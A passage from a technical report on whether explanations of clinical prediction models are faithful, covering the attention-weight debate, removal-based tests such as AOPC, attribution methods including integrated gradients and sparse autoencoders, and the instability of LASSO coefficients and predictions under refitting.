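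Another objection is that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights separately for each input, which made them too easy to find. The hypothetical sepsis model from the start of this report shows the problem. Patient A's log-odds of −0.6 include +1.0 from lactate and +1.5 from the culture order. If the lactate coefficient were 1.25 instead of 0.5 and the culture coefficient were 0, lactate would contribute +2.5 and A's score would be the same. Nobody would conclude from this that the original coefficients fail to explain the score. The new coefficients also define a different model, because they raise Patient B's risk from 20% to 83%. A set of coefficients would be a real alternative only if it gave the same predictions for every patient.

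Attention allows far more such coincidences. To keep a yes-or-no prediction the same, the weights only have to sum to one and produce the same log-odds. The average discharge summary in the diabetes data has 1,858 words, so 1,856 weights are free to vary as long as all the weights stay positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter are not surprised that a search with this much freedom succeeds.

They also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Suppose a note mentions both septic shock and a noradrenaline infusion, and either would be enough for a high predicted risk. A network that puts its attention weight on the first phrase would make the same prediction if the weight were on the second, but the first phrase could still be what produced its actual prediction. Jain and Wallace reply that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. That would be more useful to a doctor,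 who might otherwise think that correcting one phrase would lower the score, but a heat map that leaves out some explanations may still be accurate about the one it shows.

### A fairer adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversary is a complete second network, trained on the whole dataset to match the first network's predictions with different attention. For each input, training minimises

|p₂ − p₁| − λ KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)

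where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' predicted probabilities, KL is a measure of how far the second network's weights are from the first's, and λ sets how strongly training rewards the difference.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's fairer adversary succeeded on both clinical tasks they tried, predicting diabetes and distinguishing acute from chronic anaemia. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. For diabetes, the second network matched the first's F1 of 0.775 and its predictions differed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while its attention weights were 0.41 away on a scale that ends at 0.69. For anaemia, its F1 was 0.942 against the first's 0.938, and its weights were 0.48 away. When they pushed the diabetes weights further, to a distance of 0.65, the F1 fell to 0.690. Wiegreffe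 and Pinter call the impression left by the input-by-input search a considerable exaggeration, but they confirm that adversarial weights exist and say this should make researchers pause before treating attention as "one true, faithful interpretation".

"Attention is not not Explanation" draws its strongest evidence in favour of attention from using the weights to guide a simpler network, which processes each word without access to its neighbours. On diabetes, this network had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.503 with the adversary's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. So the LSTM had given high weights to informative words, which the adversary mostly had not. On anaemia, however, the adversary's weights did as well as the LSTM's (0.932 against 0.931).

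The diabetes comparison is somewhat biased against the adversary. The adversary's guiding weights came from the version with an F1 of 0.690, not the one that had matched the original network. The guide test also measures whether the weights mark words that predict diabetes, not whether the LSTM depends on those words, so a textbook's list of diabetes terms might do well on it too.

A simpler check is to train the network with equal weights throughout. If it predicts just as well, the learned weights add nothing that needs explaining, or as Wiegreffe and Pinter put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." On two news-sorting tasks, equal weights lowered the F1 by less than 0.01. The F1 fell more on the clinical tasks, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, so the learned weights did improve those predictions. The check can still be informative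 for new designs. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) tried equal weights in two networks that decode brain signals. Average performance changed by at most 0.36 points, and the learned weights were already almost exactly equal. Anyone who publishes a clinical heat map could run this check by training the model one more time.

### What remains of the clinical results

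Wiegreffe and Pinter don't challenge the low correlations between attention weights and gradients in the hospital notes, a part of the original argument they found convincing. Those correlations are limited evidence, though, because gradients don't give the true ranking of which words matter most either.

Both main objections apply to the shuffled and adversarial weights in the clinical study, because the researchers froze the rest of the network and altered each patient's weights separately. Only the first applies to the log-odds weights used at test time, which also go into a frozen network but follow one rule for all patients rather than being tailored to each note.

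Retraining with log-odds weights also answers the first objection, because the LSTM and the last layer were trained with those weights. But it isn't the adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter ask for, because the weights come from a fixed list of words instead of a trained attention layer, and the comparison covers overall accuracy, not each patient's prediction. The experiment shows that a network can predict about equally well with weights that nobody would call its reasons. It can't show that the original network's predictions didn't depend on its own attention weights, because two networks can reach the same prediction in different ways.

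Clinical writers have applied this warning inconsistently. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, cites Jain and Wallace and cautions that a large weight on one moment of a brain-wave recording doesn't show that this moment caused the predicted depth of anaesthesia. It then credits attention with "genuine interpretability" because the weights in one model matched the known effects of anaesthetics on brain waves, and says that another model identified which moments of a drug infusion most influenced its estimates. The match shows only that the weights are plausible, and the second claim is the kind of inference the review had just cautioned against.

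### Why some networks react more than others

The task partly explains why changing the attention weights left the predictions unchanged. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that altering the weights reduced performance much more when a network handled a pair of texts or generated new text than when it classified a single text. A model that predicts one risk from one patient's record belongs to the less sensitive group.

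The similarity of the hidden states is another part of the explanation. Mohankumar and colleagues added a penalty for similar states during training, which lowered their similarity measure by at least 80% on both the anaemia and the diabetes task. Accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points for anaemia and fell by 0.3 for diabetes. Across their tasks, shuffling the weights changed the predictions more than it had without the penalty, as it should if the weights matter. Developers can therefore make a network more sensitive to its weights with little loss of accuracy, although a state that differs from its neighbours may still carry information from earlier words.

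Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero instead of moving them, and scaled up the rest so that they still summed to one. They used networks that sort questions by topic and reviews by rating. Zeroing the largest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of cases neither changed the network's decision. They then zeroed weights from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good.

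In every network with a recurrent or convolutional layer before the attention, ranking by gradient changed the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Ranking by the product of the two often needed slightly fewer removals still. In networks with no such layer, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better, and the decision changed after far fewer removals. One would expect this if the earlier layers spread each word's information over many states. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

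### An attention model that passed

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, applied the same zeroing method to a network that forecasts the next value of each measurement in a patient's record, and got a positive result. For every variable, the network stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. One set of attention weights covers the latest values and another covers the slopes. The network uses them to compute two corrections, which it adds to the latest value of the variable it is forecasting. Each weight applies to one variable's data, not to a recurrent state that mixes several.

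Joshi and Hauskrecht tested two sets of attention weights on Physionet, a collection of intensive care records with 37 variables. For each forecast, they set the three largest weights in each set to zero, rescaled the others and measured the change in squared error. The error rose by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), to roughly 19 times its original average of about 0.0023. Zeroing the three smallest weights changed it by −0.00001. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

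The first result shows that these forecasts depend on the heavily weighted variables as a group. The contrast with the smallest weights adds little, because removing three weights already close to zero can hardly change a weighted average. The test left out Serrano and Smith's random and gradient rankings, which would have been harder comparisons, so it can't show whether attention finds the most important variables or only some important ones.

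The size of the increase, which ranged from 19% for troponin to about 130-fold for oxygen saturation, is also hard to interpret. The network always adds the latest value directly to its forecast, so zeroing weights never removes that value. The extreme error for oxygen saturation may therefore come partly from corrections that make no sense once the weights have changed, not only from lost information. This is the frozen-parameters objection again, and it applies equally whether attention passes or fails a test.

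These weights are also limited in what they can explain about one patient, because CVTA computes them without using the measured values. It uses only which variable it is forecasting, which variables staff have measured and how long ago. Two patients with the same measurement times get the same weights, even if one has a lactate of 1 and the other a lactate of 20. Bicarbonate had the largest weight, 0.22, in a very high lactate forecast. Joshi and Hauskrecht interpret the weights behind that forecast as matching the physiology of a critically ill patient, but bicarbonate would have had the same weight if every result had been normal.

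Passing the test in this design is evidence against the claim that attention weights never reflect what a model depends on. The result doesn't carry over to an LSTM with attention over its hidden states, where each weight covers a mixture of inputs, and it may not carry over to the same design on other data. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested one attention mechanism for detecting fake speech under two conditions. The weights correlated with the measured effects of intervening on the network in one condition (0.62, p = 0.03) but not in the other (−0.28, p = 0.35), although the heat maps were numerically stable in both. Joshi and Hauskrecht ran their test on Physionet, but the average attention patterns they interpret clinically come from MIMIC-III, so those patterns still need to be tested.

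## Does removing the highlighted data change the prediction?

Overwriting attention weights can leave a network with a combination of weights and hidden states that it would never produce in use. Researchers can avoid this by changing the patient's data instead and letting the network recompute everything. If an explanation highlights the right measurements, removing them should change the prediction more than removing other measurements. Raw attention weights usually do better than random scores on this test, but often worse than other attribution methods. The size of the gap, and sometimes which method does better, depends on what researchers replace the removed data with.

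### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes after removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is how much it changes after keeping only those inputs. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

The hypothetical sepsis model gave Patient A a risk of 35%. The arithmetic list ranks the culture order first and lactate second. The textbook list, which leaves out the culture order, ranks lactate first and heart rate second. Removing an input here means setting it to its reference value, so it adds nothing to the score.

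| | Arithmetic list: new risk | Change (points) | Textbook list: new risk | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top input | 11% | 25 | 17% | 19 |
| Remove the top two | 4% | 31 | 8% | 28 |
| Keep only the top input | 8% | 28 | 5% | 31 |
| Keep only the top two | 18% | 17 | 11% | 25 |

Researchers usually remove several amounts of data and plot the prediction against the share removed. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) lies between the original prediction and this curve, and amounts to the average comprehensiveness. Averaging the first two rows gives an AOPC of 28 points for the arithmetic list and 23 for the textbook list.

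The faithful list has only a slightly higher AOPC, because lactate and heart rate also affect the score. An AOPC therefore means little without a comparison, and most studies include at least random importance scores.

A ranking by coefficient would fail this test for Patient B. Removing the culture order, which it ranks first, does not change the predicted risk, while removing lactate lowers it from 20% to 3%.

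### What replaces a removed measurement

Unlike a formula with three variables, a hospital record has no obvious reference value for each variable. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of removing a measurement from intensive care records: deleting it, replacing it with the variable's median in the training data, and replacing it with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable in time.

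Suppose a patient's lactate was 4.0 at 8:00 and 4.2 at noon, the median is 1.7, and a heat map highlights the noon reading. If researchers delete that reading, the network gets a record in which nobody tested lactate at noon. The prediction may change because of the missing test as well as the missing result, since doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. If researchers replace the reading with the median, lactate appears to have returned almost to normal within four hours, which may be medically implausible. If they replace it with the nearest value, 4.2 becomes 4.0 and the prediction will hardly change, even if the network depends heavily on high lactate.

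Yeo and colleagues use the nearest value for their main results because they consider it the most realistic alternative. This produces believable records, but it mostly tests whether the network depends on the difference between neighbouring readings, so a measurement that stayed abnormal for two days could look unimportant.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

Two attribution methods did best in the tests by Fan and colleagues, and both use gradients. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline record, such as one with median values, and moves every input in small steps to the patient's actual value. At each step, software calculates the gradient, which is how sensitive the prediction is to each input. The score for input i is

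IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for input i along the path)

where xᵢ is the patient's value and bᵢ the baseline value. The scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's. In a linear model the gradient is simply the coefficient, so the score is the coefficient times the distance from the baseline, the same contribution that worked for LASSO.

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the prediction's sensitivity to that weight. The invented four-hour network had weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and its hidden states, each taken alone, would have given log-odds of +1, −1, +1 and −1. With the other weights held fixed, the sensitivity to each weight equals the log-odds from its hidden state. The products are therefore +0.6, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, which sum to the network's log-odds of +0.4. A state with a large weight but log-odds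 of 0 would score 0, although a heat map of the raw weights would show it as dark. In networks with several attention layers, the method also has to combine the products across layers.

Fan and colleagues compared six methods on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. They used three kinds of network on three prediction tasks, making nine pairs of model and task. The networks were StageNet, which is recurrent; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a transformer. Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so they could test it on only six of the nine pairs. They scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) and counted how often each method won.

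| Method | Beat random scores | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a baseline input and passes the differences back layer by layer. GIM adjusts gradients to account for how attention layers compensate for changes. DeepLIFT did worse than random scores three times, each time on a network with attention. LIME also did worse than random scores three times, but it used only 200 altered copies of each record, and more might have helped.

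The table supports using gradient-weighted attention or integrated gradients over the other four methods, but it doesn't establish which of the two is more faithful. If they were equally good, a given one would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time, and win counts don't show how large the differences were. Fan and colleagues say the only exception to gradient-weighted attention's lead was the transformer that predicted length of stay. That transformer was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58–59% for the other two networks. But their table shows gradient-weighted attention losing to integrated gradients twice, so poor training on one task can't explain both losses.

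Gradient-weighted attention has a clearer advantage in speed. It was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which was 36% faster than LIME. At those rates, explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take about three hours with gradient-weighted attention and more than 40 hours with integrated gradients.

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is a faithful and efficient way to interpret predictions "when leveraged properly", by which they mean attention multiplied by gradients. The six methods they compared did not include raw attention weights, so the result does not support the heat maps that most clinical papers print. Fan and colleagues also did not test gradients alone, so the comparison can't show how much the attention weights add. In Serrano and Smith's experiments on text, the weights added only a little.

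Fan and colleagues also recommend adding attention layers to recurrent networks, because this made explanation easier without reducing accuracy. Performance didn't drop on most of their measures, but the F1 score for ketoacidosis fell from 0.17 to 0.06. They also don't state what replaced the removed inputs, so their scores are hard to compare with those from other studies.

### Raw attention on four networks

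Yeo and colleagues tested raw attention weights on the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, with more than 130 variables. Their networks predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. Four of the networks had attention weights. Two of these were versions of a transformer that sorts each measurement's value into a bin, and only one version was pretrained to forecast later values. The other two were HyMaTE, which combines a transformer with another kind of sequence model, and STraTS, a transformer that takes in the exact values.

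The table gives the AOPC for each replacement, averaged over the tasks and both databases, when 5% to 50% of the measurements were removed. An AOPC of .053 means the predicted risk changed by about five percentage points on average.

| Replacement and method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearest value:** raw attention | .053 | .019 | .051 | .016 |
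| Integrated gradients | .060 | .051 | .049 | .067 |
| Random scores | .002 | .003 | .002 | .007 |
| **Median:** raw attention | .085 | .033 | .082 | .019 |
| Integrated gradients | .100 | .086 | .098 | .106 |
| Random scores | .022 | .014 | .023 | .025 |
| **Deletion:** raw attention | .191 | .068 | .143 | .038 |
| Integrated gradients | .112 | .061 | .066 | .095 |
| Random scores | .006 | .005 | .004 | .009 |

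When the removed data was replaced with the nearest value, raw attention beat random scores on every network, so the weights carry some information about what the predictions depend on. They did about as well as integrated gradients on the transformer without pretraining and on HyMaTE, but far worse on the other two networks.

Deletion reverses much of this, putting raw attention ahead on three of the four networks. When the median replaces the values instead, raw attention is behind on all four, and on STraTS it does worse than random scores. This is probably because each method suits a different kind of removal. Yeo and colleagues used median values as the baseline for integrated gradients, so its scores reflect how far a result departs from a typical one, and replacing the result with the median tests the same thing. An attention weight applies to the whole measurement, including the fact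 that someone made it, and deletion removes all of that.

The right replacement therefore depends on the purpose. A hospital that suspects its model relies on which tests doctors order can test this by deleting measurements. A doctor who wants to know whether an abnormal result raised the score needs to replace it with a normal one. A paper that reports only one replacement answers only one of these questions, and the method that performs best on that question might not perform best on the other.

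The two transformers have the same design and nearly the same AUC for death, but pretraining cut raw attention's AOPC from .053 to .019 with the nearest-value replacement. The AOPC of integrated gradients fell only from .060 to .051. A hospital could therefore update its model without losing accuracy but end up with much less informative attention heat maps.

The results for sufficiency are less favourable. When Yeo and colleagues kept only the 10% of measurements with the most attention, the pretrained transformer's predicted risk of death in MIMIC-III changed by 25 points on average, compared with 5 points when they kept a random 10%. Integrated gradients also did worse than random on the transformer without pretraining (16 points against 6). A random tenth of the record may cover more variables and hours than the top-ranked tenth, and so give a more balanced picture of the patient. High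 comprehensiveness therefore doesn't mean that a doctor could understand the prediction from the highlighted measurements alone.

### Faithful weights that look less plausible

Yeo and colleagues also checked whether each method highlights signs of organ failure. They used SOFA, which grades failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. For example, a creatinine above 1.2 mg/dL counts as a sign of kidney trouble. They calculated an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen measurement with a SOFA grade above zero ranks higher than one with a grade of zero. Raw attention averaged .54 to .57 across the four networks, and random scores averaged .50.

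This weak match could mean that the weights are poor explanations, but accurate explanations could also match weakly. If a network predicts a low risk because a patient's kidneys and lungs are working well, a faithful explanation should highlight normal results, which would lower its AUC. Yeo and colleagues call agreement with SOFA necessary but not sufficient for clinical plausibility, though "necessary" seems too strong for low-risk patients.

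The individual results also vary widely around the averages. For the pretrained transformer's predictions of death, raw attention had an AUC of .47 in MIMIC-III and .62 in MIMIC-IV, although both databases come from the same hospital.

In one experiment, a change to STraTS made its attention weights more faithful but less plausible. Each layer of STraTS averages its output with its input, which Yeo and colleagues think makes the hidden states too similar. They replaced this with the more common step of adding the two and rescaling the result. For deaths in MIMIC-III, raw attention's AOPC rose from .010 to .046, close to the .048 for integrated gradients, but its agreement with SOFA fell from .61 to .54. Someone who chose the version with the more medically sensible heat maps would therefore have chosen the less faithful weights.

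### A dictionary of clinical concepts

Yeo and colleagues mainly propose replacing scores for single measurements with a dictionary of patterns that recur across patients. To build the dictionary, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's hidden states from a few active components. Each of the 1,280 components is one dictionary entry and covers a few variables and up to four time windows. One entry, which a language model labelled as acute kidney injury, combines rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output. A separate selector then picks the entries that matter most for a patient's prediction.

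With the nearest-value replacement, this method had the highest AOPC on four of the five networks tested, including .086 on the transformer and .097 on HyMaTE. With the median replacement, it had the highest AOPC on only one network, by .001. Its good results are also partly expected, because the selector is trained to choose entries whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

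To check how much this training explains, Yeo and colleagues trained the selector on the transformer's hidden states without the dictionary. The AOPC for deaths in MIMIC-III fell from .149 to .038, so the dictionary also contributes. However, a standard sparse autoencoder without time windows or variable lists reached .155 with a modified selector, so the windows and lists make the entries readable rather than more faithful. A panel of clinicians rated most of the sampled labels as accurate, which is evidence that the labels are plausible but not that they are faithful.

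### Studies that skip the removal test

Some researchers judge explanations by comparing them with medical knowledge or with what later happened to the patient. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) set out to explain CLMBR-T-Base, a foundation model (a large network that hospitals can adapt to different tasks) trained on 2.57 million patients' records. They trained a smaller transformer to imitate its predictions and applied SHAP to the smaller model.

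Of the events that SHAP highlighted for long hospital stays, 31% were of types that earlier research had linked to that outcome. For transfers to intensive care, the figure was 27%. The paper describes this as good alignment with clinical knowledge, but it gives no comparable figure for randomly chosen events. The most frequently highlighted events were vital signs such as heart rate, which staff record very often, so a random selection might also contain many of them.

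More seriously, the SHAP values describe the imitation rather than the original model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the two. They support the imitation partly by showing that it scored slightly better than the original on long stays, but a good copy should make the same predictions, including the same mistakes. Because CLMBR-T-Base is publicly available, they could have deleted the highlighted events from patients' records and run the original model again.

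In *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) checked whether the variable ranked first in an explanation matched the vital sign that had set off an alert for a deteriorating patient. One of their two Australian datasets recorded that vital sign for each alert, and they found agreement of 0.47 to 0.8. They concluded that the explanations aren't trustworthy enough to guide treatment, but could help developers find faults in a model.

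*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the models predicted alerts up to eight hours ahead and that the comparison covered only correct predictions. SHAP on boosted trees ranked an administrative variable, such as length of stay, first for 37% of the patients, and such a variable can never match a vital sign. The explanation may still be faithful, because the model may have used length of stay. The test shows whether an explanation identifies the patient's coming problem, which matters for choosing a treatment, but it can't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

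In the earlier version, agreement between methods also fell quickly as the list of top variables got longer. For the deterioration model, all methods agreed on the top variable for 84% of patients, on the top two, in any order, for 20%, and on the top three for less than 3%. If an alert lists three reasons, two of them may therefore depend on the developer's choice of method.

Yadav and Subbian applied 14 heat-map methods to their model of circulatory failure and examined the maps for two patients. For each patient, many of the methods gave sharply different maps for two readings taken five minutes apart, although the patient was in circulatory failure both times. They consider this a failure of the methods, since a patient's condition rarely changes so fast. But the model could have relied on different data at the two readings, and only a test on the model could rule that out.

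The finding about future data is stronger evidence. Some methods gave importance to measurements taken after the prediction, although the model's design prevented later data from affecting earlier predictions. That importance must therefore be wrong.

Yadav and Subbian favour methods that learn a mask, a set of numbers that mark which measurements to keep, because the resulting maps change smoothly and highlight data before the failure begins. Smoothness is weak evidence for such methods, since their training can penalise abrupt changes. One of the two they recommend, DynaMask, had a lower AOPC than integrated gradients on all five networks that Yeo and colleagues tested with the nearest-value replacement. When values were deleted instead, DynaMask had by far the highest AOPC on STraTS (.252, against .095 for integrated gradients). So a map's smoothness doesn't show whether it is faithful.

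### Backup measurements and opposite effects

Removal tests can also mislead when a model can reach the same prediction in more than one way. Suppose a network gives a risk of 60% if either creatinine or urea is high, and 20% if neither is. Both are high in one patient, and the explanation lists only creatinine. Removing creatinine leaves the risk at 60%, so comprehensiveness is zero, the worst possible result. Keeping only creatinine also leaves it at 60%, so sufficiency is zero, the best possible result. The explanation is correct but incomplete, because high urea alone would also give a risk of 60%.

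An attention layer can itself compensate for deleted data. Deleting a measurement with a large weight causes softmax to redistribute that weight among the remaining measurements. If they contain similar information, the prediction barely changes, even though the network had been relying mainly on the deleted measurement.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If one measurement adds 1 to the log-odds and another subtracts 1, an accurate method may rank them first and second, but removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. Yeo and colleagues ranked measurements by the absolute size of their integrated gradients, so cancellation could have lowered the AOPC for integrated gradients. Removing measurements that raise the risk separately from those that lower it would avoid this, but raw attention weights have no sign, so they can't be used to separate the two groups.

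A prediction may also change because the altered record is unlike any in the training data. Retraining the network without the removed data would avoid this problem, but it would produce a different model, which might learn to use urea instead of creatinine. The retrained model's accuracy would show whether the data contain a substitute for creatinine, not whether the original model used creatinine.

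An AOPC is an average over many patients, so even the best method in a benchmark may explain an individual patient's prediction poorly. Hospitals could partly address this by running the test for each alert. The software would recalculate the risk without the listed measurements and show the result beside the list. If the risk stayed at 35%, the doctor would know that the list doesn't fully account for the alert.

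## Does the explanation survive retraining?

Hospitals refit their prediction models when the mix of patients shifts, a laboratory changes its equipment or another year of records comes in. The new model may predict as well as the old one, but its LASSO coefficients or attention weights may lead to a different explanation of the same patient's score. Fitting LASSO twice to the same data with the same penalty gives the same coefficients, apart from exact ties, so its instability comes from changes in the data. Attention weights can change even when a neural network is retrained on the same data, because training starts from random values.

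### Two copies of one variable

Exact ties are rare, but they show the problem most clearly. Suppose a hospital's data contain creatinine twice, once in mg/dL and once in µmol/L. After standardisation the two columns are identical. With coefficients β₁ and β₂, they add (β₁ + β₂)x to the log-odds, where x is the standardised value, so the fit depends only on the sum of the coefficients. The table shows four ways to reach a sum of 0.6. LASSO penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, and ridge regression penalises their squares.

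| β₁ | β₂ | Sum of absolute values (LASSO) | Sum of squares (ridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

LASSO excludes the last row, but the other three satisfy its criterion equally well, as does any other split in which neither coefficient is negative. Many programs update one coefficient at a time, starting from zero, and these usually assign the whole 0.6 to whichever column comes first. Creatinine would then rank above a variable with a coefficient of 0.4, whereas an even split would put both copies below it. Ridge regression always divides the coefficient evenly, because that gives the smallest sum of squares. The elastic net, which combines the two penalties, also divides it evenly.

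All the splits between the two columns predict the same risk for every patient as long as both columns are filled in correctly, so each list of coefficients is faithful to its model. The two contributions also add up to the same total every time, and only the ranking is arbitrary.

### Urea and creatinine

Real records more often contain variables that are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Urea and creatinine, for example, both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, but urea also rises with dehydration or bleeding in the gut. With such variables, LASSO has a single best solution, but a small change in the data can change the coefficients substantially.

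The arithmetic is simplest for a continuous outcome, such as length of stay, with every variable standardised. Suppose urea and creatinine have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In this year's records, length of stay has a correlation of 0.50 with creatinine and 0.47 with urea, and next year the two values swap. With about a hundred patients, chance alone could produce such a swap. The table gives the coefficients with no penalty and with LASSO and ridge penalties of strength 0.1.

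| | Creatinine, this year | Urea, this year | Creatinine, next year | Urea, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| LASSO | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ridge | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

This year, soft-thresholding reduces creatinine's coefficient from 0.50 to 0.40. Because of the correlation, creatinine then accounts for 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 of urea's 0.47. The remaining 0.09 is below the threshold of 0.10, so urea gets a zero. Someone who compared the two LASSO models would think the hospital had switched from one kidney test to the other. Without a penalty, the model gives whichever test is slightly weaker a negative coefficient, which would imply that a rise in it shortens the stay.

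The change would hardly affect predictions for most patients, because the two tests agree in nearly all of them. For someone one standard deviation above average on both tests, the LASSO models add 0.40 in either year. But the models differ for the few patients whose test results disagree. For a dehydrated patient whose urea is one standard deviation above average and whose creatinine is only half a standard deviation above, the contribution doubles from 0.20 to 0.40.

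### What correlation does to selection

Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*, using simulated patients based on 740 people who had radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Their models predicted a dry mouth or trouble swallowing, mainly from the radiation doses to nearby organs. They quantified correlation with the variance inflation factor, which is how many times larger a coefficient's variance is because its predictor is correlated with the others. It would be about 10 in the urea and creatinine example. They compared settings with a median factor of 5 or 7 with settings where it was 43, keeping the number of predictors and the number of patients (592) the same. For each setting, they drew 100 new datasets and built models on each with eight methods.

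The stronger correlation between predictors had no visible effect on the AUC or on how well the predicted risks matched the true ones, but it made the choice of predictors less stable for all eight methods, especially those that select strongly, such as LASSO. Ridge was among the most stable. Leeuwenberg and colleagues recommend against letting the data choose the predictors when correlation is high, even in large datasets. They warn that readers may take the selected predictors to be more strongly associated with the outcome than the ones left out.

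Their measure of stability is the share of predictors whose coefficients have the same sign in two refits, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.01 counted as zero. This measure favours methods that keep every predictor. In the urea and creatinine example, ridge would get a perfect score because both coefficients are positive in both years, even though a different one is larger each year. The result is therefore good evidence against reading meaning into LASSO's zeros, but it doesn't show that a ranking by ridge coefficients is stable.

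In radiotherapy, an arbitrary zero coefficient could harm patients. Clinicians use such models to choose between treatment plans, and software can adjust the doses to minimise the predicted risk. If LASSO has dropped one organ because the dose to its neighbour carries nearly the same information, the software will treat radiation to that organ as harmless. The model's AUC in past patients does not reveal this error, because the two doses rose and fell together in their plans.

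Correlated predictors may also make LASSO's predictions slightly less accurate when data are scarce. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated seven predictors, four of which had correlations of 0.8 with each other, and only three outcome events per predictor. LASSO had a median AUC of 0.868 and ridge 0.872, and the typical error in the predicted risks was 0.075 for LASSO and 0.065 for ridge. The paper attributes the difference partly to LASSO selecting a random subset of the four correlated predictors.

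### Stable predictions and stable coefficients

A patient's predicted risk can change when a model is retrained, even if the AUC doesn't. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated an outcome that depended on one predictor and gave LASSO that predictor and ten irrelevant ones. They built 1,000 models, each on a new sample of 100 patients. In 95% of the models, the average predicted risk across the population was between about 42% and 58%. For one person whose true risk was about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%.

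A real hospital has only one dataset, so Riley and Collins suggest imitating new samples with the bootstrap. Software draws patients at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then repeats every step of building the model on the new sample, including the choice of penalty, and compares each patient's new predicted risk with the original.

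Data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, show how much the result of this check can depend on sample size. The dataset covers 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. The table compares a LASSO model of these deaths fitted to all the patients with one fitted to a random subset of 500, of whom 35 died. Both models had the same eight candidate predictors, including age, sex and blood pressure.

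| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors kept | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average change in a patient's risk on refitting | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Average change for the worst-affected patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Refitted risks for a patient originally at 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |

The small model has the same list of variables and a slightly higher AUC, which stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the refits, but its predictions for some patients are nearly useless. For some patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 15% to 20% of the refitted models put the risk below 10%. A doctor who treated everyone above a 10% risk would leave these patients untreated if relying on one of those models.

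If refitting a regression changes a patient's predicted risk, the constant or at least one coefficient must have changed, because the regression computes its predictions from them. But coefficients can also change while predictions stay the same, because changes in the coefficients of correlated variables can cancel out. Checking the predictions can therefore reveal an unstable explanation, but showing that an explanation is stable requires comparing the coefficients or contributions themselves.

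### Counting how often LASSO picks a variable

The same refits can show how often LASSO selects each variable. An inclusion frequency of 95% suggests that the variable's selection doesn't depend on a few patients, while 40% suggests that LASSO could easily have dropped it in another sample. Publishing these frequencies next to the coefficients would take little extra work and would help readers see which zero coefficients might be arbitrary.

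Inclusion frequencies depend on how the software resamples the patients. Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, compared the bootstrap with subsampling, which draws fewer patients, without repeats. They simulated 17 candidate variables, eight of which had real effects, and concentrated on backward elimination, a method that removes the least significant variable one at a time. Only subsampling gave consistent estimates of the frequencies. The bootstrap was better for estimating how far selection biases the coefficients.

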